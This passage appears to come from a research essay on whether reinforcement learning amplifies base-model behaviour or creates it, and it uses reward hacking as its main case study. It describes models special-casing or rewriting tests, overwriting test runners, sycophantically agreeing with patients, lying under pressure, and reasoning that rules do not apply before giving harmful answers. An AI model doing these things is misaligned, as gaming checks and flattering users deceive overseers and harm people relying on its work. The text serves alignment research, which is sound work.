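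These starting rates also can't strictly test the amplification view, because they don't come from base models. Khalifa and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, and gpt-oss-20b had already been through post-training. Neither study measured how often the corresponding base model hacked. Both show that reinforcement learning amplified behavior that was rare just before the training began, but an earlier stage of post-training could have introduced that behavior or made it rarer.

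### Hacks that work once and hacks that work everywhere

If training amounted to conditioning on success, the share of rewarded answers that are hacks (the hack share) would stay the same as in the base model on every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) used this as their null model in *Wrong the Same Way* and looked for departures from it.

One experiment used a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to multiply two numbers between 2 and 9. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so every probability could be calculated exactly instead of estimated by sampling. In every condition, the checker accepted the correct answer to each problem and one wrong answer. In one condition, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. In another, all 64 problems had the same one. Conditions in between divided the problems into groups that each shared a wrong answer.

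Before reinforcement learning, the network answered correctly 44% of the time and had a hack share of 12.8%, because the researchers had included some of the wrong answers in its earlier training. The table shows how much reinforcement learning changed the hack share, in percentage points.

| Training method | A different wrong answer accepted on each problem | The same wrong answer accepted on all problems |
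|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, lower learning rate | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients, higher learning rate | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |

Training suppressed hacks that worked on only one problem and, in two of the three cases, strongly amplified a hack that worked on every problem. The +2.8 is not evidence of amplification because it averages ten runs whose final hack shares ranged from 2% to 56%. At even higher learning rates, training amplified the single-problem hacks too. But at every learning rate where training stayed stable, hacks that worked on more problems ended up more common.

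The explanation is that all the problems share the same weights, so an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. Suppose the network gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every problem, and that a fraction V of all its attempts pass. Where the checker accepts this answer, its advantage is 1 − V. Where the checker rejects it, its advantage is −V. If a fraction u of the problems accept it, the average push is

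u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Training therefore favors the answer if the share of problems where it works is larger than the pass rate. A hack that works on 30% of problems gains when the pass rate is 20% and loses when it is 60%, so it can grow early in training and shrink later. The full formula of Li and colleagues also accounts for how often the network gives the answer on each problem and how strongly updates carry over between problems. But it describes only one of several effects of similar size, so it can't predict exactly where amplification turns into suppression.

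To check whether shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. With separate copies, the number of problems that accepted a hack made almost no difference. Even when all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, training the copies lowered the hack share by 9 points.

The outcome depends on which problems the base model gives a wrong answer to, as well as how often it gives that answer. In the runs above, the network had learned to give each wrong answer mainly on the problems where it was accepted. The researchers also trained a version that gave one wrong answer on all problems, then varied the number of problems where it was accepted. Reinforcement learning suppressed the answer unless it was accepted on every problem, because training on the problems where it was rejected kept making it less likely.

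A KL penalty, a common precaution, pulls the hack share back toward the base model's, which hurts if training would otherwise have suppressed the hack. When the hack was a different wrong answer on each problem, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Repairing the checker is also a common precaution, but how much it helps depends on which mistakes the developer fixes. When the network had learned both kinds of hack, removing the one that worked on every problem left it 98.7% accurate, compared with 90.9% after removing the same number of scattered mistakes. At a higher learning rate, the gap widened to 38 points.

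Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain conflicting results in language models. Rewriting the test works on every Countdown puzzle, so training should amplify it. They contrast this with Zhang (2026), where the test suites had flaws specific to each task and training did not make rewarded wrong programs more common on individual tasks. Li and colleagues haven't tested their explanation on language models, and it may be hard to apply there. In their network, a shared hack is the same answer every time, whereas a coding model that special-cases tests follows the same approach but writes different code each time. Whether that counts as a narrow hack or a universal one depends on how much the model's updates on one program carry over to others.

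Their null model also shows that counting hacks can be misleading, because hacks can become a larger share of rewarded answers even when the ratio of hacks to honest successes stays the same on every problem. Suppose a model solves an easy problem honestly in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 1%, and hacks each in 1%. Hacks then make up 3.8% of its rewarded answers. If training only removed the failures on each problem, that share would rise to 26%, because the hard problem would now contribute as many rewarded answers as the easy one.

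### Easier problems leave less to gain from hacking

The pass rate depends partly on how hard the training problems are. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems in a setup where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model learned to do this without any hacking examples. They found that including easier problems can decrease such hacking.

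Both conditioning on success and the formula u − V suggest that easier problems weaken the push toward a hack that works on every problem, but don't reverse it. When hacking took off in those runs, honest attempts were passing about 35% of the time, so a hack that always passed would succeed nearly three times as often. If easier problems raised the honest pass rate to 80%, the hack would succeed only 1.25 times as often. In the formula, u is 1 for overwriting the tests because it works on every problem, so the push toward it is 1 − V. While hacks are rare, V is close to the honest pass rate, so the push would be about 0.65 at a 35% pass rate and 0.20 at 80%.

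The timing of hacking in *Countdown-Code* only partly fits this. The two models that learned to hack without examples started hacking around the time their honest success stopped improving. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, honest success fell as hacking rose, so hacking replaced honest solutions that these models had been able to find.

A lower overall hack rate could also hide routing, if the model solves the easy problems honestly and keeps hacking the hard ones.

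### Sycophancy usually doesn't have to be discovered

A model can learn to rewrite tests only after it has tried this and passed. Sycophancy is usually easier to reinforce because the model already sometimes agrees with a user's mistake and sometimes corrects it, so training can compare the two responses from the start. A reward model trained on human preferences also scores every answer, so groups of answers that all earn no reward are much less of a problem.

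In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a trait's rate changes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate. When optimization is weak, a given difference in reward therefore adds about 25 times as many percentage points to a trait that starts at 50% as to one that starts at 1%. They point out that a model that holds to the facts whatever the user believes has very little sycophancy to amplify. In every configuration they tested, differences in reward between agreement and correction made the model's behavior drift.

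They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents sycophancy from increasing during training. The penalty targets only this increase, so the model keeps whatever sycophancy it had when training began.

Wong and colleagues created a medical task with a flawed reward. Each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model gets 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. A model that always agrees with the patient would average 0.75 points. If it can't tell which patients are right, it will score higher by always agreeing than by diagnosing independently, unless its own diagnoses are right about three-quarters of the time. The researchers describe the model as learning sycophancy gradually in this task, in contrast to the sudden outbreaks of hacking in their coding task.

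Related kinds of dishonesty can grow even when the reward doesn't directly favor them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tests whether models will state something they believe is false when users or instructions pressure them to. After ordinary training on bug fixing, the share of lies rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one constitution model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. After training on hackable tasks, the shares were 29.4% and 20.0%. The researchers ran the ordinary training only once for each model, so these increases are tentative. If they hold up, they can't be explained only by which answers earned reward, because the bug-fixing task didn't reward lying to users.

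### Misbehavior tied to a context

*Wrong the Same Way* is about updates that carry over between problems. *RL creates split personas*, a 2026 essay, extends a similar idea to personas. The essay presents a framework but no new experiments, and its author considers the framework far from proven.

According to the essay, rewarding a hack updates the model in two ways. It makes the model more likely to hack in general, and more likely to hack specifically in situations like the one where the hack was rewarded. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general update but does little to remove the context-specific one, so the model behaves well in conversation but cheats in difficult coding environments.

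Several findings from *It's Just a Small Weapon* fit this description. When the hackable coding training also included conversations that rewarded following the constitution, the models hacked just as much on coding tasks, but they still hacked about half as often as the original model on text tasks unlike the training environments. The experiment with the grader paragraph comes closest to showing both updates. Midway through training, the model also gave harmful answers to up to a third of requests without the paragraph. By the end, that rate had fallen below 1%, while the rate with the paragraph had reached 96%. But the researchers had penalized harmful answers without the paragraph, so the training directly taught the model to distinguish the two situations.

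In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation prompting also made hacking depend sharply on the prompt. With an instruction that described the loophole, the models hacked in nearly every attempt during training, and they almost stopped when the researchers removed the instruction. But without such an instruction during training, hacking learned on the puzzles spread to HumanEval, so the range of contexts in which models hack can be quite broad.

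The essay also applies amplification to a model's written reasoning. A well-behaved model may almost never write that it is about to do something bad, so reward has little chance to reinforce this. It is more likely to write that a situation is only a simulation or that a rule does not apply, and these excuses can lead to the same reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the constitution models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not cover the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Training a model more thoroughly in good character may therefore change how it justifies misbehavior more than whether it can learn to misbehave.

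### From mild hacks to serious ones

*RL creates split personas* proposes that misbehavior can amplify itself, because rewarding a slightly bad behavior makes worse behavior more likely in similar situations, where it can be rewarded too. A model could then learn a serious hack that it had effectively no chance of trying at first.

Suppose a coding model special-cases tests in 1 of 100 attempts and rewrites them in 1 of a million. At that rate, it would have less than a 2% chance of rewriting the tests even once in 16,000 attempts, the size of the hackable coding training described above. If learning to special-case tests made rewriting them a thousand times more likely, the same number of attempts would include about 16 rewrites. The rate of rewriting measured before training would then underestimate the risk.

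Escalation also requires the worse behavior to earn more reward than the milder one. Rewriting the tests, for example, would earn more than special-casing only on tasks where special-casing fails to pass them. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could have rewritten the test at any time, but in the final evaluation all its hacks changed the target and none changed the test.

The limited evidence on broader escalation is mixed. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, extreme misalignment, such as calls for AI supremacy, stayed at or below 0.5% of answers to open-ended questions after every kind of training. However, when acting as agents in simulated companies, models rewarded for hacking took harmful actions slightly more often, and models rewarded for answering harmful requests took them even more often. None of these experiments followed a model from a mild hack to a serious one. To do that,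 researchers would have to measure the serious hack's probability repeatedly during training that rewards only the mild one, then check whether a task that requires the serious hack has become learnable.

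## When "it was already in the base model" explains nothing

A claim about where a behavior came from is useful only if it rules something out, and "it was already in the base model" can rule out almost nothing. Suppose a coding model learns to special-case tests and then to rewrite them. If the base model rewrote tests once in a million attempts, someone could say the behavior was already there. They could say the same if the rate were one in 10³⁰, even though no feasible amount of sampling would have revealed the behavior and no training run could have found it by chance.

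### Every output has some probability

Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never returns zero, so every complete output has a probability above zero. If that is enough for a behavior to be "present in the base model", then every behavior is present, and knowing this doesn't help predict which ones training will make common.

A network with random weights meets the same standard. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and finds them all about equally likely, it gives any particular 100-token program a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. In this sense the program was already in the network before it had learned from a single word of text. (Top-p sampling can exclude an output entirely, but that is a property of the sampling program and not of the network.)

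Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a solution as already in the base model only if its probability exceeds a cutoff, ε, tied to the number of attempts. Evidence can then contradict the claim. For example, a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 solved 844 math problems after reinforcement learning, 83 of which the earlier model had missed.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly separates training that makes already accessible behaviors more likely from training that makes new behaviors accessible. It argues that this distinction matters more than whether the training uses imitation or reinforcement learning. Good example answers can teach a model behaviors it would not have produced alone, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for diverging from the reference model may only amplify behaviors that were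 already accessible.

### The choice of description

A probability cutoff makes no sense for exact outputs. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of about one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Yet the model may have just written that answer, and may write an equivalent one in nearly every attempt. Any practical cutoff would count almost everything the model ordinarily writes as something it can't write.

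Researchers therefore have to count classes of outputs, but they can define a class as broadly or as narrowly as they like. The table describes the same training run in several ways, using invented numbers for the running example.

| Description of the behavior | Rate before | Rate after | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one particular 100-token program that special-cases the tests | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.6% | 6 × 10²⁷ |
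| Special-cases the tests | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| Passes the tests by any means other than solving the task | 1.2% | 61% | 51 |
| Writes a program that doesn't do what the prompt asked | 98% | 62% | 0.63 |

Anyone who chooses how to describe the behavior after seeing the result can reach whichever conclusion they prefer. They can argue that training created the behavior by citing the exact program, which the base model would never have produced in practice, or that training amplified it by citing special-casing, which the base model produced regularly. Under the broadest description, training even seems to have reduced bad behavior, because most of the base model's programs didn't work.

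A researcher can prevent this by choosing the description before training, writing down how to classify outputs, and applying the same rules to both models. The description should also match the question. To explain why a model special-cases tests, a researcher needs the base rate of special-casing, not of shortcuts in general. But a less natural description sometimes predicts better. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to rewrite tests on puzzles later hardcoded results on ordinary programming problems, so a broader description would have given a better forecast. How broad the description should be depends on how far an update on one output carries over to others, which researchers have to establish by experiment.

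Wu and colleagues group solutions by their final answer, which puts a lucky guess in the same class as a careful derivation. Qu considers a related case, in which a model reliably solves a task but fails separate tests of the steps the task supposedly requires. He recommends reading the successful solutions before drawing any conclusion about training. The model may have used a different method or recalled a memorized answer, or the tests may have been faulty.

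The choice of prompt can, in the same way, empty the claim that a behavior was already in the base model. A base model will write almost any program if the prompt contains the program and asks for a copy. The relevant base rate is therefore how often the base model produces the behavior on the prompts that training will use.

A model can also represent a concept without tending to act on it. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on the post-trained version, which suggests that post-training reuses much of the network's learned representations. But a model could represent the idea of rewriting a test, and explain it well when asked, while almost never rewriting one on a coding task.

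### Measuring the work in bits

The logarithm of the amplification factor gives a convenient measure of how much training changed:

bits of amplification = log₂(rate after / rate before).

Each bit is one doubling of a behavior's probability. Special-casing went from 1% to 60%, a gain of 5.9 bits. A behavior that goes from 1 in 1,000 to 90% gains about 10 bits. If a behavior requires 100 particular choices in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, its base rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and raising it to 50% takes 99 bits.

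In the 10-bit case, it is useful to know that the behavior was already in the base model. A few thousand samples would reveal it, and a developer could make it harder to learn by making it rarer before reinforcement learning. In the 99-bit case, the base model would need about 10³⁰ attempts to produce the chain once, which at a million attempts per second would take more than a million times the age of the universe. If training still made the chain common, its presence in the base model wouldn't explain how. A developer would need to know what did, which might be partial credit or what the model learned on easier tasks.

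Bits of amplification also show how much the description matters. If B is a class of outputs and y is one output in it, then

log₂(π(y)/π₀(y)) = log₂(π(B)/π₀(B)) + log₂(π(y | B)/π₀(y | B)).

The program in the table gained about 92 bits. Only 5.9 come from special-casing becoming more common, and the other 86 come from the model settling on one way of writing it. Conditioning on success would make this second term zero, because it keeps the relative probabilities of successful outputs. A large second term can therefore show that training made the outputs more uniform, even if it created nothing new.

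The measure barely changes when the success rate rises from 99% to 99.99%, although failures become a hundred times rarer. It also doesn't show how much the model had to learn. To complete the chain of 100 choices half the time, the model must get each one right about 99.3% of the time, a gain of just under one bit per choice. If the same simple rule gives the right answer every time, the model could learn it from much shorter chains, but if the choices are unrelated, it has to learn a hundred separate things.

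*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a different count of bits that comes closer to measuring this. It encodes each training example using the model as trained up to that point, adds up the code lengths, and subtracts the length the final model would need for the same data. The difference measures how much predictive information training stored in the model's parameters. A single rule could take few bits to store and still amplify a long chain by 99 bits. However, this method measures learning from a fixed dataset, while a model trained with outcome reward generates its own attempts.

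### Why no number marks the boundary

No fixed cutoff, such as 20 bits, can separate amplification below it from creation above it, because how rare a behavior training can find depends on the number of attempts. If learning a behavior takes about 35 successful groups, as in the key-and-hammer world, a run of 1.6 million attempts, like the one by Cheng and colleagues, could learn something with a base rate of about 1 in 46,000, which is about 15 bits below certainty. Doubling the number of attempts would raise that limit by one bit, and a different algorithm or set of tasks could raise or lower it by several.

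Cutoffs based on sampling have the same problem. Wu and colleagues drew at most 2,048 answers per problem on factual questions but up to 16,384 on some puzzles. A solution with a success rate of 1 in 5,000 would appear at least once in 2,048 answers about a third of the time, and in 16,384 answers 96% of the time. Whether it counts as new could therefore depend on how many answers were drawn.

Qu therefore treats such thresholds as choices, which researchers should report and vary to see how their conclusions change. He also points out that a solution the base model finds once in five attempts and one it finds once in 100,000 can both be cases of amplification, although the rare one is much harder to find in training. He thinks the general question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities is ill-posed, and would instead ask what further training can do with a particular model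 on a particular task.

That seems right, but many cases still fall clearly on one side of a blurred boundary. A run like Cheng and colleagues' would need more than 80 further doublings to find the chain of 100 choices by chance.

### Four tests of an origin claim

Since no single number will do, it makes more sense to ask whether a claim about origin has consequences that someone can check. Four tests cover the most useful ones:

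- the behavior appears when researchers sample the base model within a feasible budget;
- its base rate is higher than that of a control behavior of equal complexity;
- base rates predict which behavior wins across different models;
- removing the behavior's source from pretraining prevents it.

A sensible budget for the sampling test is the number of attempts the planned training run will make. The test excludes the 99-bit chain, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the behavior in training. In the key-and-hammer world, models that switched in 1 of 232 decisions would have done so often enough in a large sample to pass, yet none learned to switch within the original training budget. A model can also pass the test easily by guessing.

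The control test accounts for guessing. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gives the right answer a quarter of the time, but it gives each wrong answer just as often, so the right answer's appearance in the samples is no evidence of ability. Qwen2-7B, however, produced Clay and colleagues' film quotation in 3.5% of attempts, and it would almost never produce an invented sentence of the same length. It is hard to decide what counts as equal complexity. If researchers choose a control that is equally probable under the base model, the two rates will match by construction. Matching the number of tokens avoids this, but it doesn't account for how familiar or bizarre the wording is, so researchers should choose several controls in advance.

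The evidence is mixed on whether a behavior's starting rate predicts its rate after training. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, versions of a model that started with a higher rate generally finished with a higher one, but in *Echo Chamber* neither the formats' starting shares nor their accuracy reliably predicted which would dominate. The amplification view doesn't claim that the most common behavior always becomes dominant, so a fair test would use each behavior's share of the rewarded attempts. It would also compare versions of one model, as Clay and colleagues did.

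*Countdown-Code* comes closest to a successful removal test, but Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from fine-tuning, not pretraining, and two of their models learned to hack without any examples. Removing all the Python from pretraining would prevent special-casing, but it would also prevent the model from writing legitimate Python programs. Researchers should remove only documents that show the behavior, and compare the result with a model that lost the same amount of other code.

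The next table applies the four tests to special-casing and to a hypothetical case of rewriting the tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Special-casing the tests | Rewriting the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: cases in 100,000 attempts by the base model | 1,000 | 0 |
| Control: cases of a comparable behavior in 100,000 attempts | 5 (special-casing inputs that nobody tests) | 0 (editing an unrelated file) |
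| Prediction: correct forecasts for ten versions of the model | 9 | 5 |
| Removal: rate after reinforcement learning, without the source | 8% | 39% |
| Comparison for removal: rate without the same amount of other code | 58% | 40% |

With these results, the claim that special-casing came from pretraining would be well supported. It would also be useful, because the developer could detect special-casing by sampling and reduce it by filtering the data. The remaining 8% suggests that the model could also learn it another way, perhaps from ordinary programming skill.

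The forecasts for rewriting the tests were right only half the time, because none of the ten versions had shown the behavior and five learned it anyway. A developer would learn more from looking at the training tasks and measuring the behavior repeatedly during the run than from knowing that the base model gave it some probability.

Real results would probably be mixed. A behavior might fail the sampling test but pass the removal test, which would suggest that pretraining mattered but the researchers drew too few samples. A behavior might also be common in the base model and persist after researchers remove its supposed source. The base rate would still help with forecasting, but the researchers would have been wrong about where the behavior came from.

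### When each stage makes the next one likely

The four tests are hardest to apply when training proceeds in stages. Suppose a complicated strategy has ten parts, and the base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one right, so the whole strategy has a base rate of 10⁻³⁰. Reward then raises the success rate to 95% for one part at a time. At the end, the model carries out the whole strategy about 60% of the time. The total gain is again about 99 bits, but each stage contributes only about 10.

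The number of attempts is also manageable. If each stage takes about 35 successful groups, it needs roughly 35,000 attempts, so all ten stages need about 350,000. This works only if something rewards each part before the model can do the rest. Abdulsalam and colleagues' length-limited word puzzles provided such a sequence, and *RL creates split personas* proposes that mild hacks could lead to serious ones in a similar way.

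Every stage of this process can fairly be called amplification, but that doesn't mean the base model's probabilities explain the result. If the model had 1,000 equally likely options at each of ten stages, there were 10³⁰ possible strategies, all equally likely at the start. The sequence of rewards determined which one the model learned. So amplification is a good description of each stage and creation is a good description of the whole process, and the two views conflict only if they are meant to answer the same question.

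Researchers could measure how much the base model matters by training copies of it on the same tasks in different orders, or with different intermediate rewards, and comparing the strategies they end up with. If most copies end up with the same strategy, the base model probably had a strong bias toward it. If the strategies vary with the order, the training sequence explains more.

### Sober, Neander and the first instance

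Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute about natural selection. In 1984, Elliott Sober argued that selection explains why a trait is common in a population, but not why any individual has it. He compared selection to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but to explain why a particular child can read, one has to look at how that child learned.

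Karen Neander objected that Sober's argument reduces selection to a sieve. When selection spreads a useful change through a population, the next useful change is more likely to occur in an individual that already carries the first. Selection therefore affects which combinations of traits arise, as well as how common they become.

Sober's argument fits a single round of amplification. Reward comes only after the model has special-cased the tests, so the reward can't explain why the model did so the first time. Neander's argument fits training in stages, because rewarding one behavior can make the first instance of another much more likely.

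*The Negative View of Natural Selection* disputes Sober's argument, which Denis Walsh and Joel Pust later strengthened. It argues that they rely on a flawed counterfactual test of what is relevant to an explanation, and that on a better test, selection can help explain an individual's traits. The removal test needs similar caution because it also depends on a counterfactual. If a model would have learned to special-case even without the examples in its pretraining text, those examples were not necessary, but the model could still have learned the hack from them.

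The comparison with evolution fails in three ways. Natural selection changes which organisms survive and reproduce, but a training step changes the network itself. Reward can therefore explain why this particular model now special-cases tests, whatever Sober's argument implies about organisms. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, while a base model has learned from people solving problems, so even its rare outputs are much more useful than random ones. Finally, an update on one output can change the probability of outputs the model has never produced, whereas the spread of a gene in one population doesn't make it appear in unrelated animals.

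Conditioning is a closer comparison because it changes the behavior of the same individual. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner raises "the problem of the first instance", which is how a response can occur before anything has reinforced it. Part of his answer is that people imitate others and often meet the same rewards, which can then reinforce the copied behavior. Pretraining does much the same for a language model by training it to imitate human text.

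Stahlman and Catania (2020), in *First Instances in Phylogenic and Ontogenic Selection*, point out that variations must emerge before an environment can select them. If an individual's reinforcement history did not produce the first instance of a behavior, they regard that instance as a prerequisite for selection rather than a case of it. For the coding model, this would attribute the first special-cased program to pretraining. The first rewritten test is harder to attribute if it appeared only after reward had made special-casing common.

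### Origin may still explain the form

An advocate of amplification can accept all this and make the more modest claim that reward explains how often a behavior occurs, while pretraining explains the form it takes. Reward can explain why a model hacks in 60% of attempts instead of 1%, but not why it rewrites the test instead of changing the target if both earn the same reward. In *Countdown-Code*, that choice seemed to depend on whether the model had seen examples of rewritten tests.

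Marks and colleagues give several examples of behavior whose form seems unlikely to have come from reward. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by describing a goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning apparently got worse when it did, so reward for playing well probably didn't favor the panic.

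These examples support the claim that pretraining can shape what a model says about itself. But the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the paperclip answer shows how the model fills in a story, not that it has a goal of making paperclips. The examples also don't involve behaviors that outcome reward made dominant, so they don't show how much of a behavior's original form survives strong training.

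Pretraining trivially explains much of the hack's form. The random network gave a 100-token program a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the base model gives it about 10⁻³⁰, a gain of roughly 1,560 bits. Reward added only 5.9 bits to special-casing. But pretraining would add about as many bits to an honest program of the same length, so its contribution explains why the hack is valid Python but not why the model wrote a hack.

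A behavior's origin in the base model explains more when many different outputs earn the same reward. Clay and colleagues rewarded an exact quotation, so the reward fully determined the wording. In the circuit experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, the length limit forced the model to skip steps but didn't determine which ones. If a checker accepts any program that passes three tests, many kinds of hack can earn the reward, and the base model's habits have more influence on which one becomes common.

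Researchers can check this by comparing each hack's share of the successful hacks before and after training. If a hack that was rare among the base model's successes repeatedly displaced more common ones without earning more reward, its base rate wouldn't explain how common it became or the form the model's hacking took.
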